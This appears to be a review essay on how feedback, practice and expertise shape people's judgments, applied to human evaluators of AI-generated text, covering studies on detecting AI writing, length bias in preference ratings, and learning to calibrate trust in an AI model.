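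Hogarth calls a learning environment wicked when feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate, plentiful and clearly related to the person's judgment. Hogarth and colleagues focus mainly on whether the cases people learn from match the cases they later judge. If the two differ systematically, the environment is wicked. Random differences make learning harder, but the environment is still kind.

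They give the example of a personnel manager who hires only applicants with high test scores, and so never finds out how the others would have performed. An evaluator would be in the same position if they got feedback only on the answers they approved. Someone who routinely rejects short answers would never learn how many of them were right. The manager may also fail to notice that the best applicants have stopped applying, much as an evaluator may not notice that a developer has replaced the model.

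Perhaps the closest counterpart to the typhoid doctor is an evaluator whose employer checks their work against the majority view. If most evaluators favour long answers, choosing the long answer counts as correct, so the group's preference produces the feedback that seems to confirm it.

Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgment, while Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions were often very good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they agree on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must contain cues that have a stable relationship to the outcome, and people must be able to learn those cues through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". A fire commander judging whether a building will collapse can meet both conditions, but someone picking stocks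 lacks such cues, because if public information could predict a share's future price, the price would already reflect it.

Confidence is poor evidence that the conditions have been met. As a psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how well they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his unit's assessments were close to worthless, but he still felt just as sure about each new candidate.

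### Does AI grading meet the conditions?

Some signs of a bad answer are the same across models. The wrong answer about Brazil's population would be self-contradictory whichever model had written it. An evaluator who learns to look for contradictions can expect that skill to stay useful as models change.

Surface cues are much less dependable, because developers keep changing the models. Evaluators may cause some of the change. When their preference for lists leads a model to use lists everywhere, lists don't help to separate good answers from bad, even if they once did.

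How quickly feedback arrives depends on the task. An evaluator can run code or check a sum within seconds, but legal advice might take years to go wrong, and the evaluator would be unlikely to hear about it. Ordinary preference work, which usually has no known right answer, looks fairly wicked, while grading code with automatic tests looks much kinder.

Evaluators can also supply their own feedback. Someone who leans towards the longer answer about Brazil, then does the division, catches an error and can learn from it. Experts should have an advantage because they can check more things more quickly. But evaluators who go by surface cues don't check, so they rarely see the mistakes that would give them a reason to start checking.

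An evaluator is also unlikely to become good at grading in general. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for professionals who are skilled at some parts of their job and not others. Auditors, for instance, may be good at judging accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. An evaluator could learn to catch bugs in code and still be easily impressed by a confident answer about medicine.

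### What kind of feedback helps

Even accurate outcome feedback may teach people little. In a 1973 experiment described by Holzworth, 30 students received the result after every trial, information about how the task worked, or both. Outcome feedback was unnecessary and made performance worse.

One possible reason is that a bad choice can have a good result. *Effects of different feedback types on information integration in repeated monetary gambles* makes this point about lotteries, where people often win after choosing the worse bet. If the longer answer is right 60% of the time, an evaluator who always picks it will usually be told they were correct. But chance is not the whole explanation, because Adelman (1981) found that feedback explaining the cues worked better than outcome feedback even when the cues predicted the outcome perfectly, at least when the subject matter gave no hints about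 how the task worked.

Psychologists call this second type "cognitive feedback", and Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor divided it into three parts in a 1989 review. Task information describes how the cues relate to the truth, for example that length hardly predicts accuracy in this batch. Cognitive information describes how the person uses the cues, for example that their choices closely follow length. Functional validity information describes how well the person's judgments match the truth. They concluded that cognitive feedback helps overall, and that the benefit comes from task information.

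Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues (1992), in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, tested that conclusion. They asked 133 students to predict how many games baseball teams would win. A week later the students received one of several kinds of feedback, or none, and made their predictions again. Those who got task information did better than those who got no feedback. Students who learned only about their own use of the cues did no better than the group without feedback, and adding this to task information brought no further gain. Balzer, Hammer and colleagues (1994), in *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance*, found the same pattern with 323 students, and presenting the feedback as graphs rather than as text and numbers made little difference. So telling evaluators that they favour long answers may achieve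 little unless they also learn how length relates to quality.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) found broadly similar results in *Determinants of linear judgment*, a larger analysis that combined results from 78 papers using the lens model. In the learning studies, the correlation between people's judgments and the truth rose by an average of 0.18 over about 100 trials. Information about the task increased learning, but they found no evidence that outcome feedback or information about how people weighted the cues did.

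Their data are also hard to explain by error correction alone. On a combined measure of how well people weighted the cues and how consistently they did so, groups with task information improved by 0.35 on average, but groups without any feedback improved by 0.28. The comparison is rough because the groups started from different levels. Still, people evidently improved without being corrected, and part of the improvement may have been in consistency, which can increase while the weights stay wrong.

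Explaining the cues can help experienced professionals too. Holzworth summarises a trial in which 11 doctors estimated the chance that simulated patients with sore throats would have a positive throat culture. After a lecture and three sessions of computer feedback over six months, their estimates were better calibrated and closer to those of a statistical model. The trial was very small, and the cases were much tidier than AI answers.

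The psychologist Joshua Klayman objected that experiments like these underrate outcome feedback, because researchers usually tell participants which cues to look at, whereas in real life people often have to discover the useful cues themselves. He had 36 students predict the behaviour of a computer display without pointing out several of the cues that controlled it. The students used outcome feedback to find these cues, and did so more effectively when they could design their own tests. For evaluators, being told that a judgment was wrong may likewise be a good way to discover that a model invents court cases, even if it is a poor way to learn exactly how much weight to give a response's length.

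Feedback can also backfire. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, an analysis of 607 effects from many kinds of task, found an average improvement of 0.41 standard deviations, but more than a third of the interventions lowered performance.

### Why practice could make things worse

Practice can also make a shortcut faster and more automatic. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that chess masters can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which lets them find a good move without calculating every possibility. An evaluator who has picked the longer answer thousands of times may likewise start to do so without thinking. But chess players lose games when they rely on misleading patterns, while an evaluator without feedback has no similar sign that a shortcut is failing.

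Checking a first impression also takes effort, and people often don't bother. Kahneman and Klein use a puzzle in which a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, which would bring the total to $1.20. About half of students at top American universities and about 90% at some less selective ones get it wrong, although checking takes only a few seconds. Evaluators who earn a fixed amount per answer have even less reason to check.

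Baseball scouts may be the most worrying comparison. They had plenty of opportunity to learn what makes a good player, but Kahneman and Klein report that the scouts still gave too much weight to how a player looked.

The findings on expertise give this view some support. After accounting for differences between tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts weighted cues no better than novices did, but applied their weights more consistently. If an evaluator gives length too much weight, becoming more consistent means favouring long answers more reliably. This is evidence that experience can entrench a habit, but not that it makes people give a cue more weight. Speed alone doesn't show that evaluators are relying more on surface cues either, since skilled evaluators are also quick.

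Paying people to be accurate may not improve their judgment. In a 1986 study that Holzworth describes, students could follow a simple rule that gave the right answer 70% of the time. Unlike a blanket preference for long answers, this rule was worth following. Students who could earn money for doing well did worse than those who couldn't, and people who had expertise, or thought they did, used the rule less and also did worse. Those who did badly tended to change strategy after a wrong answer, which is a poor response when even the best strategy fails 30% of the time.

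### Predictions to test

Neither account gives much reason to expect exposure or unsupervised practice to reduce reliance on surface cues. Under the error-correction account, reliance should stay about the same, while under the automatic-habit account, evaluators should become faster and more set in their ways. A clear fall in reliance without feedback would be evidence against both accounts, unless the evaluators had been checking answers for themselves.

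Outcome feedback should gradually reduce evaluators' reliance on a surface cue, and reduce it further when the cue often misleads and sometimes appears without other cues. Explaining to evaluators how far they can trust each cue should work faster. Domain experts should do better than other evaluators on points they can check easily, but not on points they don't check.

The most demanding test of what evaluators have learned is a change of model. Evaluators who have learned how well a cue predicts quality in one model's answers should become less accurate when that relationship changes, and for a while they may do worse than newcomers. Those who have learned to check the content should keep most of their improvement.

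## Comparisons of experienced and inexperienced evaluators of AI text

Researchers can test these predictions by having people who already differ in experience judge the same texts. Such comparisons are fairly easy to run, and some show very large differences, but they are hard to interpret because people who differ in experience usually differ in other ways too.

### Frequent users who recognise AI articles

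The most striking difference between experienced and inexperienced evaluators comes from a detection task. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers to decide whether a person or an LLM had written each article in a series. In the first batch, 30 articles came from American newspapers and magazines, and GPT-4o wrote another 30 from the same titles and subtitles. For each article, the freelancers saw only the text and gave a verdict, a confidence rating from 1 to 5 and a one-paragraph explanation.

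The four "nonexpert" freelancers either didn't use LLMs or used them only for tasks other than writing. The five "experts" used LLMs for writing every day or every week, and most worked as editors or proofreaders.

| | Nonexperts (4 people) | Experts (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles caught | 56.7% | 92.7% |
| Human articles wrongly flagged | about 52% | about 3% |
| Average confidence (out of 5) | 4.03 | 4.39 |

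The nonexperts flagged human articles as AI-generated almost as often as AI ones, so they could hardly tell the two apart. Overall, they were right about 52% of the time and the experts were right about 95% of the time, yet the two groups were almost equally confident.

Nobody had trained the experts or told them which verdicts were right, but ordinary use of ChatGPT can provide something close to outcome feedback on detection, though it rarely does on quality. People who ask ChatGPT for a draft know that ChatGPT wrote it, and editors who work on both ChatGPT and human drafts see many examples of each and usually know which is which. The experts' results therefore don't necessarily contradict the prediction that exposure alone should achieve little.

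How people use LLMs may matter more than how often. One nonexpert, who worked in finance and operations, used LLMs every day, more often than three of the experts did. The other three nonexperts all wrote or edited for a living, so that was not enough to make someone an expert either. These are only hints, since there were just four nonexperts.

### Better surface cues

The nonexperts tended to suspect any "fancy" or unusual word, and any text with a neutral tone. They also thought that people were more likely than AI to write grammatically, whereas the experts knew that people make more grammatical errors. The experts looked for words that LLMs overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and recognised formulas such as "not only … but also", lists of three things and vaguely optimistic endings. One expert noticed the names of the people in the articles. An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63.3%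 of the GPT-4o articles and in 70% of Claude's articles in a later batch.

Most of the experts' cues are still surface cues, such as overused words, which a reader can spot without checking anything. When Russell and colleagues sorted the experts' explanations, 53.1% mentioned vocabulary and 35.9% sentence structure, while only 7.2% mentioned factual accuracy. The experts did better mainly because their cues were more reliable signs of AI text, at least for these articles. They could still make the same kind of mistake as everyone else. When they wrongly flagged a human article, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because a journalist had used a word like "delve".

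The nonexperts' mistakes appear to be common ones. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) had 4,600 people judge whether short personal profiles, like those on Airbnb or a dating site, were written by a person or by AI. The AI profiles came from GPT-2 or GPT-3, both much weaker than current models. In the three main experiments, participants were right only 50–52% of the time. The researchers then fitted two regressions, much as in the lens model. One predicted whether readers would suspect AI, and the other whether AI had in fact written the profile.

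| Feature of the profile | Change in odds that readers suspected AI | Change in odds that AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | +11% | +23% |
| Repetition | +8% | +47% |
| Grammatical problems | +5% | −15% |
| Rare word pairs | +4% | −33% |
| Long words | +3% | −22% |
| Contractions | −5% | +13% |
| Words about family | −9% | no clear change |
| Greater length | −10% | no clear change |

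Readers correctly treated nonsense and repetition as signs of AI text, but they gave repetition far too little weight. They took grammatical problems, rare word pairs, long words and contractions as evidence for the wrong source. The profiles did contain useful cues. A separate group of crowdworkers marked profiles that seemed nonsensical or repetitive, and a simple rule based on those marks identified the source with 58.8% accuracy, compared with 51.7% for people who judged the source directly.

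These habits also make readers easy to exploit. The researchers trained a model to predict which AI profiles would pass as human and showed its selections to new participants, who judged 65.7% of them to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written.

The nonexperts in the article study made similar mistakes about grammar and unusual words, although they read much longer texts from much better models. This suggests that people bring these cues from ordinary reading.

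### When the model changed

Russell and colleagues gave the experts four more batches of 60 articles, each with a different source of AI text. For the third batch, GPT-4o paraphrased its own articles sentence by sentence. The AI articles in the fourth came from o1-Pro, a reasoning model that OpenAI released during the study. For the fifth, the researchers paid each expert $45 for a list of the clues they used, combined the lists into a guidebook, and told o1-Pro to avoid the clues in it, a method they call "humanization". The table below gives the share of AI articles each expert caught and, in brackets, the share of human articles they wrongly flagged.

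| Source of AI text | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.7% (3.3%) | 96.7% (0%) | 86.7% (6.7%) | 90.0% (6.7%) | 93.3% (0%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% (0%) | 80.0% (30.0%) | 100% (0%) | 96.7% (13.3%) | 93.3% (6.7%) |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100% (0%) | 86.7% (10.0%) | 93.3% (0%) | 100% (10.0%) | 93.3% (0%) |
| o1-Pro | 96.7% (6.7%) | 90.0% (10.0%) | 16.7% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 93.3% (0%) |
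| o1-Pro, humanized | 90.0% (23.3%) | 86.7% (10.0%) | 0% (3.3%) | 100% (0%) | 93.3% (0%) |

Annotator 3 caught 93.3% of the paraphrased articles, 16.7% of the o1-Pro articles and none of the humanized ones. The o1-Pro articles contained contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually", which Annotator 3 took as signs of a human writer. Annotator 3 mentioned formality in none of the explanations for the second and third batches, but in 66.7% of those for the o1-Pro articles and 83.3% of those for the humanized ones. Contractions also misled the readers of GPT-2 and GPT-3 profiles, so an expert can evidently go back to a beginner's cue when the usual ones disappear.

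Annotator 2 caught 80% of Claude's articles and wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones in that batch, so overall accuracy fell from 98% to 75%. This annotator relied more than the others on spotting overused words and had never used Claude, which overuses different words. Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, because three other experts who hadn't used Claude still caught at least 96.7% of its articles.

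These two cases fit the prediction that people who have learned one model's cues will struggle with another's. But the other three experts did well, even with o1-Pro and its humanized articles. Perhaps they had learned more general cues, or more of them. Annotator 4 paid attention to how an article flowed and why it included particular details, and Annotator 5 to whether the quotations sounded like real speech. Because the experts used different cues, they rarely made the same mistake, and their majority vote was right on 299 of the 300 articles. The exception was an o1-Pro article about a possible hidden planet, which three experts missed because they didn't find enough clues in its vocabulary and sentence structure.

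### How common the skill is

The way the researchers recruited their experts makes it doubtful that most people who write with LLMs can detect AI text. They began with five freelancers, one of whom did almost perfectly. They then tried ten more people with similar backgrounds, frequent LLM users who had edited AI text. These recruits first judged five articles that had fooled most of the original group. The five who got at least four right went on to judge the rest of the first batch, and four of them reached the required 90%. The researchers mention only those four in the body of the paper and explain what happened to the others in the appendix.

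The experts' 92.7% comes from the same articles that the researchers used to select them, so the four later batches are a fairer test. In those batches, the experts caught an average of 85.5% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 6% of the human ones, which is still very good.

Luck can't explain this result, because someone guessing would have about a 19% chance of passing the five-article trial but practically no chance of getting 54 out of 60 right. The skill is real, but it is unclear how many frequent users have it. Five of the 11 frequent users who tried became experts, compared with none of the four nonexperts. If experience made no difference, there would still be about a 15% chance that all five successes were frequent users. However, the trial was hard and may have excluded people who would have done well on the full batch. Picking the best people also made sense because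 Russell and colleagues were looking for the upper limit of human performance.

The paper has some small inconsistencies that don't affect its main result. The nonexperts' false-alarm rate is 51.7% in a table and 52.5% in the text. The experts' rate is 4.0% in the table and 3.3% in the text, and the average of their individual results is 3.3%. The total number of judgments is 1,790 in one place and 1,740 in another, perhaps because only the larger figure includes the recruits' trial. A table from a pilot with short stories gives the best annotator a false-alarm rate of 93.3%, which is more likely the share of human-written stories that this person identified correctly.

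Larger studies have found a weaker link between experience and detection, or none. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiments, people who reported more technical knowledge were no more accurate. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, the experiment with pairs of Czech texts, frequency of AI use did not predict accuracy. Neither measure shows whether someone has spent time closely reading and correcting AI prose, which may be what the successful editors had in common.

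*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports that, among 1,054 people judging news items, those who said they were more familiar with fake news were better at telling whether a person or a machine had written an item (r = 0.35). But about 98% of the items were machine-written, so someone who suspected every item would have scored very well without being able to tell the two kinds apart. People who know a lot about fake news may simply be more suspicious. The reported numbers are also inconsistent. The paper gives a total of 2,318 judgments, or about two per person, but says that everyone judged at least five items.

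### Long wrong answers and short right ones

Detection experts might be no better than anyone else at noticing that an answer is wrong. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) compared two groups on that task. Wu and Aji had GPT-4 answer each of 40 general questions in 12 ways, varying the length and adding factual or language errors to some, and edited the answers by hand where necessary. For example, a correct answer about dealing with stress recommended exercise, sleep and a healthy diet, while a version with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of yoga and flute-playing.

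A crowd of 377 online workers and a group of 20 "experts" compared the answers in pairs. The researchers turned their choices into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. Under this system, the expected score of answer A against answer B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings, a win counts as 1 and a tie as half. Long answers had about 100 words and short ones about 50.

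| Kind of answer | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major errors, long | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major errors, short | 937 | 832 |

Crowd evaluators preferred long answers with major errors to short correct ones, with Elo ratings of 1025 and 970. This gap corresponds to an expected score of 58% for the long answer. Experts preferred the short correct answers, which they rated 1029 against 892, for an expected score of 69%.

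The experts still preferred longer answers, but the paper's findings on how strongly seem to conflict. Wu and Aji report that the experts had the weakest bias towards length of any group of judges, including two LLMs. But when the researchers asked for separate ratings of accuracy, helpfulness and language, the experts favoured longer answers on helpfulness more strongly than the crowd did. The experts' preference was also stronger in the overall ratings, where, averaged over all six kinds of content, a long answer scored 154 points above its short counterpart with the experts and 93 points above it with the crowd.

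The crowd's erratic choices pulled all of its ratings towards the starting value of 1000 and made every effect look small, which is probably part of the explanation. Comparing the effect of length with the effect of errors within each group is more informative. For the crowd, halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 121 points, while adding major errors to a long one lowered it by only 66. For the experts, the drops were 133 and 270 points. Length therefore counted for almost twice as much as major errors with the crowd, and about half as much with the experts. The experts relied less on length relative to accuracy, even though their ratings showed at least as strong a preference for long answers.

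Length also affected their judgments of accuracy. Neither the long nor the short correct answers contained factual errors, but the experts rated the long ones 1180 for accuracy and the short ones 1040. The crowd's gap was smaller, at 1056 to 963, though again this may be because its choices were more erratic.

It is less clear what kind of experience made the difference. An "expert" in this study was someone with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. Wu and Aji removed questions that needed specialised knowledge, so the study was a weak test of domain expertise. The crowd workers probably had far more practice at online tasks, since only those who had completed more than 5,000 were accepted. So the group with more practice was, if anything, more easily impressed by length.

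The experts' ratings are also imprecise because the experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 pairs, or about three for each combination of answer types. The Elo system can partly compensate by drawing on the other comparisons, but a gap of 137 points between two kinds of answer is still a rough estimate.

### Trained writers and other readers

In creative writing, style is part of what evaluators judge. A cliché can be both a fault in a story and a sign that an LLM wrote it, so it is hard to tell when an evaluator is relying on it too much.

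*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compares 28 readers from master of fine arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing with 516 other college-educated readers. When the AI text came from models given only instructions and examples, the MFA readers preferred human writing by odds of roughly eight to one. The other readers rated the AI's writing quality higher, choosing it in 50–62% of trials depending on the model. The MFA readers also agreed with each other more about writing quality, with a kappa of 0.41 against 0.08 for the others, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

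*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) compares expert and lay preferences before and after an AI received additional training on a particular author's books. Before this training, experts preferred the human text for its writing quality in 82.7% of comparisons and lay readers in 44%. Afterwards the figures were about 38% and 31%, so both groups now mostly preferred the AI text, and the gap between them had shrunk from nearly 39 percentage points to about 7. The paper suggests that the training may have removed the clichés, awkward phrases and ornate language that had helped experts recognize the AI text. The writing may really have improved, or the experts may have been reacting to a few recognizable features and judging the rest of the text by them.

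Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, argue more directly that experts look beyond surface features. They measured 17 features of 1,471 stories, from sentence length to shifts in emotion, and estimated how much each feature mattered to each of 101 readers. The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly non-experts, gave more weight to readability and rich language. The other, mostly experts, cared more about thematic development, rhetorical variety and changes in mood.

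The data came from five earlier studies, and the readers did not all read the same stories. Business students judged film synopses, some of them written by a small model. Critics judged either stories from *The New Yorker* alongside AI versions, or synopses by a professional novelist and by GPT-4. If the synopses the students read differed mainly in readability, readability would predict their choices best, whatever they cared about in general. A fair comparison would need both groups to read the same texts.

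Experts also say that they rely on more than surface features. In *Art or Artifice?* (2023), literary experts said they recognised AI stories by weak endings, a lack of subtext and characters who disappeared without having any effect. *Art or Artifice?* concludes that they used creative execution rather than spurious cues. But two of them also mentioned odd syntax and repeated phrases, which readers can notice without thinking about the story. People also sometimes give sincere reasons for choices they never made, so the experts' other explanations may not describe how they decided.

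### Judging empathy

More experienced evaluators are not always more accurate, especially when the correct answer is unclear. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, asked three communication experts and a group of online crowd workers to rate supportive replies in 200 conversations. They rated 21 aspects of the replies, such as whether a reply validated the other person's emotions. People had written the replies, but developers could use the same kinds of rating for chatbots.

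The crowd gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21. The median kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.33 between experts and the crowd. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the second figure, but 0.33 matches its detailed results.) In one conversation, a reply began "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated a personal problem as something everyone has. One crowdworker agreed, but others thought it validated the person's emotions, showed understanding or encouraged them to say more.

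Kumar and colleagues suggest that the crowd may have followed a heuristic like "it's the thought that counts" and credited kind intentions regardless of what the reply said. That would be a form of cue reliance, but they did not test this explanation. They also suggest that the two groups may have put in different amounts of effort.

For some of the conversations, the people who had asked for support rated the replies themselves. On six of the nine aspects they rated, the crowd's ratings were closer to theirs than the experts' were. The researchers point out that the crowd and the support-seekers may both have been being polite. But if a good reply is one that makes someone feel understood, the crowd may have been better judges of it. The experts applied the researchers' definitions more strictly and consistently, but that doesn't necessarily mean they were right about how a reply feels.

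### Differences other than experience

A group's label may be a poor guide to its members' ability. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked people to classify uses of the word "they" in Reddit comments as plural, generic or singular. Online workers who had declared a background in English language were right 68.5% of the time, and those who hadn't were right 69.0% of the time. Seven local students, chosen for their good work in linguistics classes, averaged 80.8%, but with so few students, their lead over the online workers was not statistically significant. The task did not involve judging AI text, but many studies of AI evaluation also identify experts by asking people about themselves.

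The time spent on each answer could also explain the difference between the groups. Wu and Aji's experts spent about two minutes on each comparison. The crowd had to wait at least 20 seconds before submitting an answer, but the paper doesn't report how long they took. Anyone who reads an answer properly should notice that ten cups of coffee a day is bad advice for stress, so the experts may just have read more carefully. Differences in care are less of a concern in the study of AI articles, because both groups earned the same amount per article and had to write a paragraph about each one.

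Motivation may matter more for some judgments than for others. In one experiment, Jakesch and colleagues offered half of the participants a $3 bonus, on top of a basic payment of $1.40, for judging at least nine of 12 profiles correctly, but their accuracy was only 51.6%. People who took longer over a profile did no better either. Extra effort doesn't help much when evaluators are looking for the wrong signs, but it should help more with factual errors, which a motivated evaluator can look up.

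Selection is harder to rule out. The successful detectors may have had a good ear for prose before they used an LLM, which could be why they became editors. Clients who need AI drafts improved will also tend to keep hiring people who can spot the flaws. In that case, the editors' skill would be a cause of their experience as much as a result of it. To separate the two effects, researchers could randomly assign people to spend several months either editing AI drafts or doing other work, and test everyone before and after.

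## Experiments with repeated judgments and feedback

Experiments that assign experience at random have mostly used feedback within a single session rather than months of editing. People clearly learn when someone tells them the right answers, but it is less certain how much they learn about surface cues.

### Telling two continuations apart

For *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, researchers gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of Czech texts from many genres and asked it to continue them in the same style. They then paired about 100 words from each AI continuation with about 100 from the real one. Each of 254 native speakers (average age 24) saw 17 of these pairs and three easy ones that tested their attention. For each pair, they chose the more readable text, then the one they thought a person had written, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. About half, chosen at random, saw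 the right answer after every pair, while the others saw only a summary of their results at the end.

The researchers then fitted a regression for each group to predict the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong).

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 65.1% | 55.4% |
| Change in odds with each further trial | +5% | no clear change |
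| Change in odds with each extra point of confidence | no clear change | −13% |
| Change in odds with frequency of AI use | no clear change | no clear change |
| Odds when the human text seemed more readable, relative to when the AI text did | 3.4 times | 7.9 times |

A 5% rise in the odds per trial more than doubles them over the session. A reader who averages 65% would go from about 55% at the start to about 75% at the end. The actual results fluctuate a good deal, but the feedback group was consistently ahead in the second half. As the theory of error correction predicts, the group without feedback didn't improve with practice. Several people in it were wrong most of the time, probably because they stuck to a false rule that nobody corrected. No one in the feedback group did that badly.

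### Unlearning the readability cue

The ratios of 3.4 and 7.9 measure how strongly readers took readability as a sign of a human writer. A reader who ignored readability would be right about equally often whichever text read better, giving a ratio close to 1. A reader who always picked the more readable text as the human one would be right whenever the human text read better and wrong whenever the AI text did, giving an infinite ratio. The ratio therefore measures much the same thing as scoring evaluators separately on pairs where a cue helps and pairs where it misleads.

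Readers found the human text more readable in only about 30% of pairs. The rough estimates below combine that share with the ratios and each group's average accuracy, but leave out the other variables in the regressions.

| | Accuracy when the human text seemed more readable | Accuracy when the AI text seemed more readable |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 82% | 58% |
| Without feedback | 85% | 43% |

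If these estimates are about right, nearly all of the benefit of feedback came from pairs where readability pointed to the wrong text.

Even so, readers with feedback did not learn to treat readability as a sign of AI text. Labeling the more readable text as AI every time would have been correct in about 70% of pairs, more than the feedback group averaged. The ratio covers the whole session, so readers with feedback may still have nearly stopped relying on readability by the last few pairs.

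The researchers modelled the groups separately and did not test whether the two ratios differed. A rough test using their published estimates gives a gap of 0.84 on the regressions' logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 0.35 and a p-value of about 0.02. The feedback group probably relied less on readability, but the evidence is not overwhelming. Asking people which text read better just before asking who wrote it may also have made both groups think more about readability.

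The results on style are weaker than they look. The researchers measured how far each AI text differed from its human counterpart on eight dimensions of Czech style. Without feedback, four of these predicted whether readers were right. Readers did better when the AI text was more static than the human one (with more nouns and fewer verbs), more like prepared writing than spontaneous speech, more cohesive, or more varied in topic, presumably because they expected AI to write like that. With feedback, only one dimension predicted accuracy, and it was not one of those four. The table shows how much the odds of a right answer rose per unit of difference, with asterisks marking p < 0.05.

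| AI text was more … | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| static | +35%* | +9% |
| prepared | +40%* | +32% |
| cohesive | +10%* | +7% |
| varied in topic | +13%* | +4% |
| general rather than particular | +1% | +8%* |

The researchers conclude that readers with feedback stopped treating such features as definitive signs of AI. But an effect can be significant in one group and not in the other even if the groups do not really differ. Preparedness mattered almost as much with feedback as without it, and the figure of 32% narrowly missed significance. By the same rough test as before, none of the five gaps between the groups is significant.

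There is better evidence that feedback improved calibration. The two groups were about equally confident on average, at 4.2 and 4.3 out of 7. Without feedback, however, people were wrong more often the more confident they felt, and those who chose 7 were right less than half the time. One would expect this pattern if a misleading cue was making them feel sure. People with feedback did well when they were most confident, although the overall link between confidence and accuracy was not statistically significant.

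Feedback may also have made up for people's earlier false beliefs. Among readers who got no feedback, those who agreed that AI writes grammatically were right more often. In the feedback group, this belief made no difference, perhaps because people who were wrong about grammar at first soon noticed. The researchers are cautious about this result, which concerns one of the nine attitudes they asked about.

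### When seeing the answer is not enough

An older experiment found that some people don't improve even when they see the right answer every time. Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2023), in *Real or Fake Text?*, made detection into a game, mostly with text from GPT-2, a model released in 2019. Players read a passage one sentence at a time. It began with human writing and usually switched to machine writing, and they had to say when. They earned five points for the exact sentence, one point less for each sentence they were late, and nothing if they were early. After every round they saw whether a human or a machine had written each sentence.

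The players came from two sections of a university course on artificial intelligence. One section got basic instructions and a fixed amount of course credit for 30 minutes of play. The other got a detailed guide to the mistakes language models make, and credit that depended on their points. Scores rose with the number of rounds played in the second section (a correlation of 0.42) but not in the first (−0.06), although both sections got the same feedback.

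The design can't separate the effect of the guide from that of the incentive. In an exit survey, having read the guide was the best predictor of a player's average score, which suggests the guide mattered, but keen students are also more likely to read guides. The result fits older experiments in which people learned more from information about the task than from outcomes alone. The Czech readers improved without a guide or a reward, possibly because it is easier to learn from two texts side by side than from a passage that changes author partway through.

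Players also gave reasons for their guesses. They averaged about 2.5 points when they said that a sentence defied common sense, was irrelevant or contradicted an earlier one, but only 1.8 when they cited grammar, which was below the overall average of 2.1. A recipe step that adds cream, for instance, is suspicious if the ingredients don't include any. Players have to remember the ingredients to notice this, but Dugan and colleagues found that such checks were a much better guide than grammar. Players got faster as they played more, even though slower rounds tended to earn more points.

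Some students discovered that they could earn points by always choosing the last sentence without reading anything, and the researchers had to filter out their answers. Evaluators who are paid by score may learn similar shortcuts.

### Learning whom to trust

Feedback can also teach people how much to trust a source of answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this. Participants first answered 30 tricky questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. One asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. (The answer is day 9, but day 5 is tempting.) Participants then discussed five of the questions with an LLM, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, and answered again after each conversation.

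In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The 123 students in Experiment 1 were told the right answer after each conversation, while another 128 in Experiment 2 got no feedback. The table shows how many accepted the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation.

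| Assistant's record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

These percentages are very high, partly because the last question was the one each participant had felt least sure about. Still, without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not visibly reduce the assistant's credibility. Even with feedback, most people followed an assistant they had just seen fail four times. Afterwards they rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7 on average, so their stated opinion of it was a poor predictor of their behavior.

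In Experiment 3, a harder test, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. For each student, the last question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Some students had no conversation and saw only a line giving the assistant's answer.

| | Reliable assistant | Unreliable assistant |
|---|---|---|
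| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, participants followed the reliable assistant far more often than the unreliable one. Without feedback, they followed the unreliable one slightly more often (48% compared with 38%), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

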